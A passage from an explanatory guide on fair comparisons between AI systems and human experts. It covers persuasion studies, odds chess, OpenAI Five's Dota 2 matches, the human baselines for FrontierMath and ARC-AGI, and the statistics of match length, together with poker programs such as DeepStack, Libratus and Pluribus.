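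Preparation was therefore not enough to close the gap. But the AI also had the advantage of writing messages about five times as long as the debaters' and sending them almost at once. So the researchers tested a version that was limited to roughly the debaters' message length and had to wait before replying.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
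|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters did equally well, which suggests that the unrestricted AI won because it delivered more material rather than because it was better at choosing what to say. The number of factual claims supports this explanation, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered less, as the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

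The experiment restricted the AI's message length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Testing one version that wrote long messages slowly and another that wrote short ones instantly would separate the two effects. The limit of about 50 words may also have forced the AI to write in a way that didn't suit it, while the debaters chose their own length.

The human persuaders had handicaps of their own. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped persuaders from using prepared answers. Persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, and they had to write, although people can speak much faster than they type. Hackenburg and colleagues say that spoken or face-to-face conversation might give a different result.

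Being limited to text chat may matter most for the professional canvassers, who ask people for support or money. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a British fundraising firm and an AI tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but the people they were trying to persuade couldn't hear or see them.

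Letting an AI write 294 words in a second is unfair if the claim is that AI understands persuasion better than a champion debater. If the claim is about what will happen when a political campaign uses chatbots, the unrestricted version is the right one to test, because no campaign will slow its software down. Hackenburg and colleagues report both restricted and unrestricted results, so readers can use whichever fits their question.

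### Odds games in chess

For centuries, chess players have used handicaps to measure differences in skill. In an odds game, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. In Go, the weaker player gets extra stones on the board.

Odds are especially useful when a machine wins every normal game, because a one-sided score, like AlphaGo's 5–0 against Fan Hui, doesn't show how large its lead is. Removing some of the machine's pieces makes the contest closer. If a chess program always beats an opponent on equal terms, scores 80% when it starts without a pawn, and scores 50% when it starts without a knight, its lead over that opponent is worth about a knight.

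In 2007 the chess program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down. It won 5½–2½, so its lead over him was worth more than a pawn. The Elo system predicts that score, 69%, for a player rated about 135 points higher, so Rybka performed at roughly that margin even with the handicap, though eight games allow only a rough estimate. In 2016 another program, Komodo, played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different handicap in each. Nakamura drew three and lost one.

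Odds chess is still slightly different from normal chess, because removing a piece makes much of both players' opening knowledge useless and changes the best strategy. The side with fewer pieces should avoid exchanges and set problems that a person may get wrong. A program built to play against perfect replies may not do this, so its results can understate what a machine could achieve at odds. Leela's developers have therefore trained special versions of the program for odds games. A lead measured in pawns applies to a particular program, opponent and amount of thinking time.

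### How to check a comparison for handicaps

A researcher can deal with handicaps in three steps, and a reader can follow the same steps with a published result.

1. List every departure from the normal conditions, for both sides. The seven kinds of fairness are a good checklist.
2. For each departure, write down whom it hurts. A rule that applies to everyone may still hurt only one side, as the bans on sweeping and textbooks did.
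3. Test the result with and without the departure, and change only one thing at a time.

The third step is often expensive, and sometimes impossible. A researcher who can't do it should at least report the likely direction of the effect. If the winner had a handicap, whether it was the system or the people, the claim that the winner is stronger becomes more convincing. The result is harder to interpret when the handicap helped the winner, as in most of the cases above.

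"Normal conditions" also need a definition. A doctor at work can consult a library and colleagues, but a candidate in a medical exam cannot. Which conditions to use depends on whether the claim is about medical practice or exam performance.

A match that Elon Musk proposed in November 2025 is a good exercise because he announced some of the rules in advance. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. T1, the South Korean team that had just won the 2025 world championship, accepted the challenge, according to another Sheep Esports report (2025), and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss it. The match does not appear to have taken place by early December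 2026, and in November Musk still referred to Grok 5 as a future model.

| Proposed rule | Whom it hurts | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok sees the game only through a camera, with normal human vision | Grok, compared with programs that read the game's data directly | Play some games with direct access to the data |
| Grok reacts and clicks no faster than a person | Grok, if the limit is an average person's speed, because professionals are faster | Play at an average person's speed and at a professional's |
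| Grok learns by reading and experimenting, without training data made for the game | Grok, if it may play only a few practice games | Test it after 100 practice games and again after a million |

The two Sheep Esports reports differ on the second rule. One gives the limit as average human ability, and the other says only that Grok would be no faster than a human. T1's players are far quicker than the average person, so they would have a clear speed advantage under the first version. Under the second, Grok could be as fast as the fastest of them.

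The third rule is even vaguer, because "experimenting" could mean anything from an evening of practice to more games than all five T1 players could finish in their lifetimes. Grok could also have been trained on years of guides and match reports, so it would not start as a beginner.

The announced rules leave out several other conditions. They do not limit how precisely Grok may click, which was part of the complaint about AlphaStar. They do not specify whether T1 could study Grok's earlier games, as Kasparov wanted to do with Deep Blue's. And if a single program controlled all five characters, it would not have to communicate with teammates, as T1's players would.

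Most of the players and commentators Sheep Esports quoted expected T1 to win under these rules. A win for Grok over several games would therefore be impressive, provided xAI published the amount of practice and the speed limits. A loss would be much harder to interpret, because Grok might have had poor strategy or might have had good strategy but read the screen too slowly. To find out which, xAI would have to let Grok play T1 again with direct access to the game's data and every other rule unchanged.

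## Choosing a human team and scoring a group of people

T1, the League of Legends team that accepted Musk's challenge, is a standing team whose five players train and compete together. A researcher who can't get such a team might invite five strong players who have never played together. A headline writer could call either group "a team of professionals", but the invited players have had no time to agree on tactics or learn one another's habits.

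When several people or teams take part separately, the researcher also has to turn their results into one number, such as the average, the best result, or the pooled score, which is the share of problems that at least one of them solved. OpenAI's matches at the video game Dota 2 show how much the choice of team matters, and a 2025 mathematics contest shows how much the scoring rule matters.

### Dota 2: from a duel to the world champions

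In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, chosen before the game from a pool of more than 100. Some heroes work well together and some are strong against particular opponents, so choosing heroes is itself a skill.

OpenAI started in 2017 with a simpler version of Dota 2 in which one person plays one bot. That August, the bot beat a professional known as Dendi on the main stage of The International, the game's biggest tournament. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot "beats the world's top professionals at 1v1 matches". *More on Dota 2* (2017), which OpenAI published five days later, gives the opponents' ratings, and Dendi's was far from the highest. He was a former world champion rated 7,300, while a semi-professional who helped test the bot was rated 7,500.

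Two other opponents were better choices. Arteezy, whom OpenAI called the top player overall, had a rating of 10,000 and lost all ten of his games. SumaiL, the top one-against-one player, had a rating of only 8,300 and lost all six of his, but he then won two of three games against the previous day's version of the bot, which had beaten Arteezy 10–0. The ratings were a poor guide to who would do best one-against-one, perhaps because they come mostly from the team game.

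A duel also leaves out teamwork, and OpenAI considered the full game far more complex. Its next program, OpenAI Five, controlled all five heroes on a team. In June, OpenAI (2018) reported results against teams of increasing strength. The program won every game against a group of spectators who ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles of players but had never played as a team. An amateur team that trained together ranked only at the 93rd percentile, yet it won one of its first three games. We would expect this if practising together helps, but so few games can't establish that it does.

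For a public match on 5 August 2018, OpenAI brought together five well-known players: Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. OpenAI (2018) placed them at the 99.95th percentile, the top one in 2,000, and reported that four had played professionally. That could describe former or current professionals, and OpenAI had listed Blitz as a former professional the year before. Canaan and colleagues describe the five as semi-professionals in the 99th percentile, which would be the top one in 100.

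Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this match and the main ones that followed.

| Date | Human side | Kind of team | Rules | Games OpenAI Five won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini, MoonMeander | Assembled for the event | 18 heroes, a courier for each player | 2 of 3 |
| 9 August 2018, in private | Team Secret | Professional team | The same | 1 of 3 |
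| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Professional team | 18 heroes, one courier per team | 0 of 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese stars | Assembled, with three former teammates | The same | 0 of 1 |
| October 2018 to February 2019, in private | Team Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance | Professional teams | Limited heroes, one courier per team | 10 of 10 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Reigning world champions | 17 heroes, one courier per team | 2 of 2 |

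The first two rows give the best evidence that the choice of team mattered. The matches were only four days apart and had the same main restrictions, but OpenAI Five beat the assembled group and lost to Team Secret. Team Secret may have had better players, better teamwork or both. Finding out would require matches against two teams of equally skilled players, only one of which had trained together.

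The public losses at The International are harder to interpret because the rules had also changed. A courier is a unit that carries items to the heroes. Normally a team shared one, and opponents could kill it, but in the earlier matches each hero had its own invulnerable courier. The constant supply of healing items let OpenAI Five attack almost without a break. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI doubts that the new rule caused the losses, though the program had trained with it for only six days. The hero lineups had also been provided by a third party, not chosen by the program.

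The two teams that beat OpenAI Five at The International differed in prize money and in how long their players had been together. paiN Gaming was a standing team that had already been eliminated from the tournament. OpenAI called it one of the top 18 teams in the world, presumably because it had qualified. The other team was a group of Chinese players who had won about $1 million each in prize money, compared with $350,000 for paiN's players, but only three of them had been teammates. OpenAI did not know beforehand whom it would play, because that depended on who was available and willing. Career prize money also doesn't show how well a player was playing that week.

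### What the limited choice of heroes left out

OpenAI Five never played with the full pool of heroes. In 2019 it could play 17 of the 117 available, and neither team could use certain items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five also received the game's data directly, an advantage similar to AlphaStar's view of the whole map.

The limit on which heroes could be played applied to both sides but hurt the human players more. OpenAI Five had practised only the restricted game, for the equivalent of 45,000 years by the time it played OG. The professionals had built their careers on the full game, and much of what they knew about the 100 excluded heroes was useless.

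The restriction also made choosing heroes much easier for a computer. There are about 11 million ways to pick two teams of five from 18 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion from 117. Before the August 2018 match, OpenAI had its program estimate the chance of winning for each of the 11 million. After the heroes were chosen for the first game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%, though human observers thought the teams were about even. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave the program a bad lineup, and it estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost.

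OpenAI (2019) reports that it tried to widen the pool of heroes by training for several weeks with up to 25, but the program's play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players, far below professional level. OpenAI expected further work to solve the problem, but retired the program from competition before doing that work.

OG was a standing team and had won The International in August 2018, so "world champions" was accurate. But a ranking site placed it only 11th at the time of the match (Irpan, 2019). Irpan didn't think this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had beaten several other professional teams and was still improving. The ten private wins in a row support his view. A careful headline would be "OpenAI Five beats reigning world champions 2–0 in a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes."

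### The public trial and the team that won ten in a row

OpenAI then let anyone play against the program from 18 to 21 April 2019 to see whether people could find a reliable way to win, as they had with the 2017 bot. Visitors to The International that year had played over 1,000 games against the bot and found three tricks that worked, such as leading a crowd of computer-controlled units around the map while others wore down its tower.

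This time 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but the program still won 99.0% of the rest. They also describe OpenAI Five as having defeated 99.4% of human players, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) refers to 99.4% of challengers. But 99.4% is the proportion of games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, so 99.1% of teams never did.

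One team won ten games in a row against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would do that only about once in 1,000 tries, so this was almost certainly skill. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team kept split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map so that the opponents can't defend them all. The team had found a weakness that the bots' two games against the world champions did not reveal.

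The people who beat the program were strong players. GamesBeat counts 115 of them, with an average rating of 6,500. The year before, a rating of 5,500 had put a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile. The program's 99.4% win rate depends on who signed up to play, so it is weak evidence of how the program would do against the best teams.

Human teams won only 0.6% of the games on average, but if one successful team is enough, people can beat OpenAI Five.

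### Forty mathematicians, eight teams and 23 questions

The research organisation Epoch AI had to choose between such rules when it looked for a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the contest that the organisation held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2025. About 40 people, in eight teams of four or five, had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

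Epoch put the teams together itself, so they were more like the group OpenAI assembled in August 2018 than like Team Secret. About half the members were undergraduates, many with strong competition records, and the rest were subject experts, who could include people still studying for a PhD in the field. Epoch tried to match the 16 advanced questions to the participants' specialities, but no team had experts in all four advanced subjects.

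OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the best models at these problems, answered the same questions.

| Result | Questions answered correctly | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | About 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams, pooled | 8 | 35% |

The model scored about half a question above the average team, one question below the best team, and three below the pooled score. Epoch considers the model and the average team roughly equal because there were so few questions.

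Pooling raised the human score by less than one might expect. If each team had a 19% chance of solving any given question, independently of the other teams, the chance that all eight would fail is 0.81 multiplied by itself eight times. The expected pooled score would then be:

1 − 0.81⁸ = 1 − 0.185 ≈ 81%

That is about 19 of the 23 questions, but together the teams solved only eight, so they must have solved largely the same ones. An average score of 19% means about 35 correct answers across the eight teams, so on average between four and five teams solved each of those eight questions.

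A ninth team of the same kind would therefore probably have raised the pooled score very little. Giving the teams more time might have helped more. Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Even at two hours each, 23 questions would take 46 hours of work, and a team of five had 22.5 hours in total. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

The contest's scoring could also have lowered the percentages. Advanced questions earned two points and general ones earned one, with an extra point for each subject in which a team solved at least one question. Teams competing for prizes had reason to try hard questions in several subjects, even if they could have solved more by concentrating on the easy ones.

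### Epoch's adjustments and the errors in the benchmark

Epoch estimates human performance on the contest questions at about 20% to 30%. It thinks the average score of 19% is slightly too low because no team had all the expertise it needed, and the pooled score of 35% is too high because pooling gives people several chances.

The contest drew 70% of its questions from the hardest of three tiers, compared with 40% for the full benchmark. Epoch calculated the human scores for each tier and weighted them to match the full benchmark, which raised the average from 19% to about 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%. Epoch based its estimate that the human baseline for FrontierMath is between 30% and 50% on these adjusted scores.

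Epoch doubts the adjustment. Under the same weighting, o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%, possibly because the easier contest questions were unusually easy for their tiers. If the method overstates human scores by the same factor, the 30% and 52% become about 15% and 27%. Human scores might not fall as much as the model's did, but the published range is at best a rough guide.

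A bigger problem emerged a year later, in June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If the contest questions had errors at the same rate, about ten of the 23 were faulty. Some of the 15 that nobody solved may have had a wrong official answer, and a team that found the right one would have received no credit for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised models' scores across the board, so they might well raise the human scores too.

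OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could have given its own model, o4-mini, an advantage. The contest results show little sign of this, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five questions.

The uncertainty about the human baseline matters much less for current models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, even before the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three tiers that supplied the contest questions. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, far above every human estimate from the contest, though people have not had the chance to answer the corrected questions.

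OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. That second claim is a pooled score across different models and attempts. The contest included no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human baseline for either figure.

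### Matching the number of attempts

The highest of several results tends to rise with the number of results, even if nobody gets better. Suppose teams and a model have the same ability, and their scores vary by chance around 20%, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of two teams will average about 23%, and the best of eight about 27%. A single run of the model will average 20%, making the model appear worse than people. A best-of-eight human score should therefore be compared with the best of eight runs by the model.

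Pooled scores rise in the same way. Epoch points out that its pooled human score gave people up to eight attempts at a question ("pass@8" in AI research), while o4-mini had one ("pass@1"). In a later test on Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not all the same six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the model's combined score as eight problems (17%), a third more than in either run alone.

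| Human score | Comparable score for the system |
|---|---|
| Average of eight teams | Average of several runs |
| Best of eight teams | Best of eight runs |
| Questions solved by at least one of eight teams | Questions solved in at least one of eight runs |

Comparing eight human teams with eight runs of one model is still imperfect, because the teams contain people with different training, while the runs all start from the same knowledge. Using different models might be closer to using different teams, but it doesn't guarantee variety. For example, pooling o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have left the score at 22%.

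A pooled score can also overstate what a group could achieve in practice. If eight teams give eight different answers, somebody has to recognise the right one. Epoch had an answer key, but a company with an unsolved problem doesn't have one. Pooling is more realistic when answers are easy to check, as with a proof that a computer can verify.

Readers also need to know how many attempts there were. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announcements of AI solutions to open problems as "a numerator without a denominator", because the failures usually go unreported. Their benchmark has 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and each model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Epoch AI reports that 17 of the 68 (25%) have now been solved by someone, with or without AI. These percentages don't show how much better the rest of the world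 is than Astra, because nobody knows how many attempts the 17 solutions took.

### TasteVal: the best of at least two experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well AI designs experiments, using a best-of-n human baseline. On each of eight AI research tasks, a person or model proposes an experiment, a separate AI runs it, and the proposer uses the results to plan the next one. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

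The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend four to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model attempted each task six times, and its score was the average of those attempts.

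The main measure is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert uses 40 hours and the model uses 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This rule favours people, because it compares their best attempt with the model's average. Opus 5.5 still scored higher, which is more convincing than beating the average expert would have been. If it had lost narrowly, the scoring rule could have been the reason. The rule also makes the baseline harder to beat on tasks with more experts, since the best attempt among four experts tends to be stronger than the best among two.

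Attempts can also be matched by cost. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, so one expert attempt cost as much as about 32 by the model. An employer could run all 32 and keep the best, because the task provides a score for each. For a claim about value for money, this comparison is fairer than one attempt each, and it would probably increase the model's lead.

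### When two people are enough: the ARC-AGI tests

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, counts how many people solve each task. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested over 400 members of the public in San Diego in early 2025. About nine or ten people tried each task, and to keep it, ARC Prize required that it be solved by "two people in two attempts or less", according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

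ARC Prize (2025) notes that AI systems get two attempts per task, as each person did. The group's ten members, however, had up to 20 attempts between them. People can solve 100% of the tasks by ARC Prize's standard because it kept only tasks that met that standard. The average person scored 60%, according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*. A system that scores 80% is therefore well above the average person but below the "human" score of 100%.

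A task can meet the standard even if most people fail it. If only one person in five can solve a task and ten people try, the chance that at least two succeed is 62%. If only one in ten can solve it, the chance is still 26%. The standard is a sensible way to remove impossible or badly written tasks, but it doesn't show that an ordinary person could solve every remaining task.

The first version of the test shows a similar gap. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study in which online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, but 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on the first version, gives examples ranging from tasks that nearly everyone solved to tasks that almost nobody solved.

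ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Every game was beaten by at least two people, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one game beat it, while only six of 12 beat another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on this version. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, explains that the model needed custom software for that result and scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC-AGI-3 uses for every company's models.

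## How many opponents and how many games a claim needs

Curly won three of its four matches, but a robot only as strong as its opponents would do at least that well by luck 31% of the time. Four matches between equal sides have 16 equally likely outcomes if there are no draws, and a given side wins three or more matches in five of them.

A confidence interval gives the range of true win rates that fit a record. The true win rate is the share of matches the system would win if both sides played forever without changing. For three wins in four, the exact 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. A system at the lower end would win three or more matches out of four only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would win three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Ace's three wins in five against the players Sony called elite give an interval of about 15% to 95%.

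| Record | Win rate | Exact 95% interval | Chance that an equal side does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% | 31% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% | 3% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% | 2% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% | Under 0.001% |

A 5–0 win doesn't quite rule out equal strength by this standard, but a 6–0 win does. Playing 100 games instead of 20 only about halves the width of the interval.

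The usual textbook formula for an interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), fails with so few games. It gives 33% to 117% for three wins in four, and exactly 100% with no uncertainty for a 5–0 win. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for small tests of language models and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that the Wilson interval is among the best for results with only two outcomes. For three wins in four, the Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95%, which is narrower than the conservative exact interval but still far too wide to support a claim about who is stronger.

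All these figures assume that the organisers fixed the number of games in advance. A side equal to its opponent has a 31% chance of being ahead after four games, but a 62.5% chance of being ahead after at least one of the four. A team that stops as soon as its system takes the lead can therefore double its chance of announcing a win.

### From a rating lead to a number of games

The Elo system makes it possible to estimate how many games a comparison needs. Its formula for the score a player should expect is:

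expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player)/400))

"Opponent" and "player" are the two ratings. If the player leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or about 64%. The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. Curly's interval of 19% to 99% corresponds to a rating anywhere from about 250 points below its opponents' to almost 900 points above.

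Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a lead that really exists, which statisticians call 80% power, and uses the usual 5% standard for ruling out equal strength. If p is the expected score and there are no draws, the number of games needed is roughly:

games ≈ ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a 100-point lead, this is (1.38 / 0.14)², or about 100 games.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Games needed, roughly |
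|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 380 |
| 100 points | 64% | 100 |
| 200 points | 76% | 30 |
| 400 points | 91% | 10 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many games. A 100-point lead matters in practice because the stronger side wins nearly two games in three, but a match of five or ten games would usually be too short to detect it.

### Opponents are a sample too

Fifty games against one person can show whether the system or that person is stronger. They are weak evidence of how the system compares with people in general, because that person's style may suit it unusually well or badly.

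Suppose a system wins 60% of its games against professionals on average, but its win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If p is the average win rate, s the standard deviation, k the number of opponents and n the total number of games, the typical error in the measured win rate is:

error = √(s²/k + (p(1 − p) − s²)/n)

| Design | Typical error |
|---|---|
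| One opponent, 50 games | 16 points |
| One opponent, 1,000 games | 15 points |
| Ten opponents, 5 games each | 8 points |
| Fifty opponents, 1 game each | 7 points |

Playing another 950 games against the same person barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 50 games over ten people halves it. The 15-point spread is invented, but Ace's results against different professionals suggest that real spreads can be large.

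A program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, has been tested both against the best players and against a wide range of players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first score gives an interval of 68% to 79% for its win rate. The second gives 49% to 77%, so even a lead of 14 games after 50 does not quite rule out equal strength. The program also spent two months on the game's public ladder, where it played a wide range of opponents and came first in all ten weekly standings.

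### Luck and recruitment in poker

Poker needs far more games than chess or Go because the result of each game depends so much on the cards dealt. In each hand (a single game) of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, share up to five public ones and may bet as many of their chips as they like. Researchers measure results per hand, in thousandths of the big blind, which is a compulsory bet. On this scale, professionals consider a lead of 50 sizeable, and a player who folded (gave up) every hand would lose 750.

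In 2015 a poker program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepStack* that even that match's 80,000 hands may not have been enough for a statistically significant result. Three later programs beat professionals in experiments with very different designs. DeepStack (late 2016) and Libratus (January 2017) played two-player poker, and Pluribus (2019) played at a six-player table.

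| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 4 | 13, five at a time |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Who they were | Self-described professionals from 17 countries | Specialists in the two-player game | Professionals who had each won over $1 million |
| Pay | Prizes of C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 for the top three | $200,000 shared, with at least $20,000 each | $50,000 shared, partly by results |
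| Completion | 11 played all 3,000 hands asked of them | All four finished | Five volunteers chosen each day from those available |
| Main way of reducing luck | Adjusted scores | Mirrored cards and many hands | Adjusted scores |
| Program's lead, with 95% interval where available | 486 ± 40 | 147 | 48 ± 49 |

Libratus's four opponents played in pairs. One member of each pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other, so a run of good cards helped both sides equally. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the program's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. With a big blind of $100, that is $14.72 a hand, or about 147 thousandths of a big blind, the unit researchers use. Testing a program against professionals this way is slow and expensive. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*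 (2026) notes that the match kept four professionals playing from morning to evening for 20 days.

The DeepStack and Pluribus teams instead adjusted the scores with a method called AIVAT. It estimates how much each new card helps or hurts a player's prospects and subtracts that change from the score as luck. It does the same for the program's random choices, such as when to bluff, but not for a person's choices, because the researchers know the probabilities only for the program's. The adjustments average out to zero over many hands, so they favour neither side.

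According to *AIVAT* (2016), cutting the standard deviation to a third gives the same statistical significance with a tenth of the data. For DeepStack, the standard deviation fell by 85%, which is equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. The overall result hardly changed, from 492 before adjustment to 486 after, but the margin of error fell from 220 to 40.

Individual results changed far more. Martin Sturc, who won first prize, finished 515 ahead of DeepStack in chips but 70 behind after adjustment. Dmitry Lesnoy went from 87 ahead, which would have earned him second prize, to 411 behind, which placed him eighth. A reporter looking only at chips could have written that three professionals beat DeepStack over 3,000 hands. After adjustment, none of the 11 who finished was ahead, and DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

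### The players who dropped out

Besides luck, the DeepStack experiment had a problem with players dropping out. Of the 33 players, 22 did not finish, and one of them played only seven hands. The 11 who finished lost by an average of 394. The 22 who dropped out played 11,852 hands in total and lost by an average of about 740, weighted by hands played, which is almost as much as if they had folded every hand.

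The prizes may help explain this. Only the top three finishers received anything, so a player who was losing badly had little reason to continue or concentrate. The site also let people play up to four games at once. Libratus's opponents had much better incentives. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

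In their Libratus paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. The objection matters because most professionals play at larger tables, where they can wait for good cards. With only two players, both must make a compulsory bet in every hand, so waiting is costly. The DeepStack paper doesn't claim that its players were specialists, and in a note it describes Libratus's opponents as "professional heads-up poker specialists".

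Brown and Sandholm built the rival program, Libratus, so they are hardly neutral. In *Science AMA Series*, an online question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) also complained that the DeepStack team had refused a match against their older program, Baby Tartanian8. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Blue but on neither poker program, told Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans* that it was unclear which was better, because Libratus played more elite professionals while DeepStack won by larger margins.

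DeepStack's larger margins are weak evidence in its favor, because weaker opponents would produce them too. Against the six finishers who did best, DeepStack won by an average of 154, close to Libratus's 147. This comparison slightly overstates those six players' skill, because choosing the best results also selects for luck that the adjustment missed. But it suggests that much of the difference between 486 and 147 came from the opponents. The results support the claim that DeepStack beat a broad group of professionals and the stronger claim that Libratus beat specialists, though only four of them.

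Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus led by 48, with a standard error of 25. The p-value was 0.028, which is the chance of a lead at least that large if the program were only breaking even. This came from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program is winning. The two-sided 95% interval runs from −1 to 97, so it just includes zero. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus led by 32 overall, with an interval of about 3 to 61, but its lead over one professional, Chris Ferguson, was not significant. Together the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus had an edge, but its size is very uncertain.

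### What people learn by playing again

A person can't exploit a system's habits the first time they play it, so a long series against the same people tests for weaknesses that single games against many strangers do not. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0, and a team in the public trial later won ten games in a row against it. Brown and Sandholm observe in the Pluribus paper that people learned to beat both the Dota 2 and the StarCraft II programs as they gained experience.

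Researchers can give opponents a fair chance to learn. Pluribus never changed its strategy, and its opponents kept the same aliases throughout, so they could track each player's habits. Pluribus's lead held fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that they found no serious weakness. Libratus, by contrast, worked out better responses every night to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most, so a weakness they found one day could be gone soon afterwards. Two of its four opponents had also played in the 2015 match against Claudico, according to Communications of the ACM.

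Software can search for weaknesses too. Moravčík and colleagues used a program that knew how likely its opponent was to take each action and chose its replies accordingly. It won more than 3,000 per hand from each of three earlier poker programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It lost to DeepStack by at least 350 per hand in every setting, but DeepStack could still have weaknesses that a better search would find.

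### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

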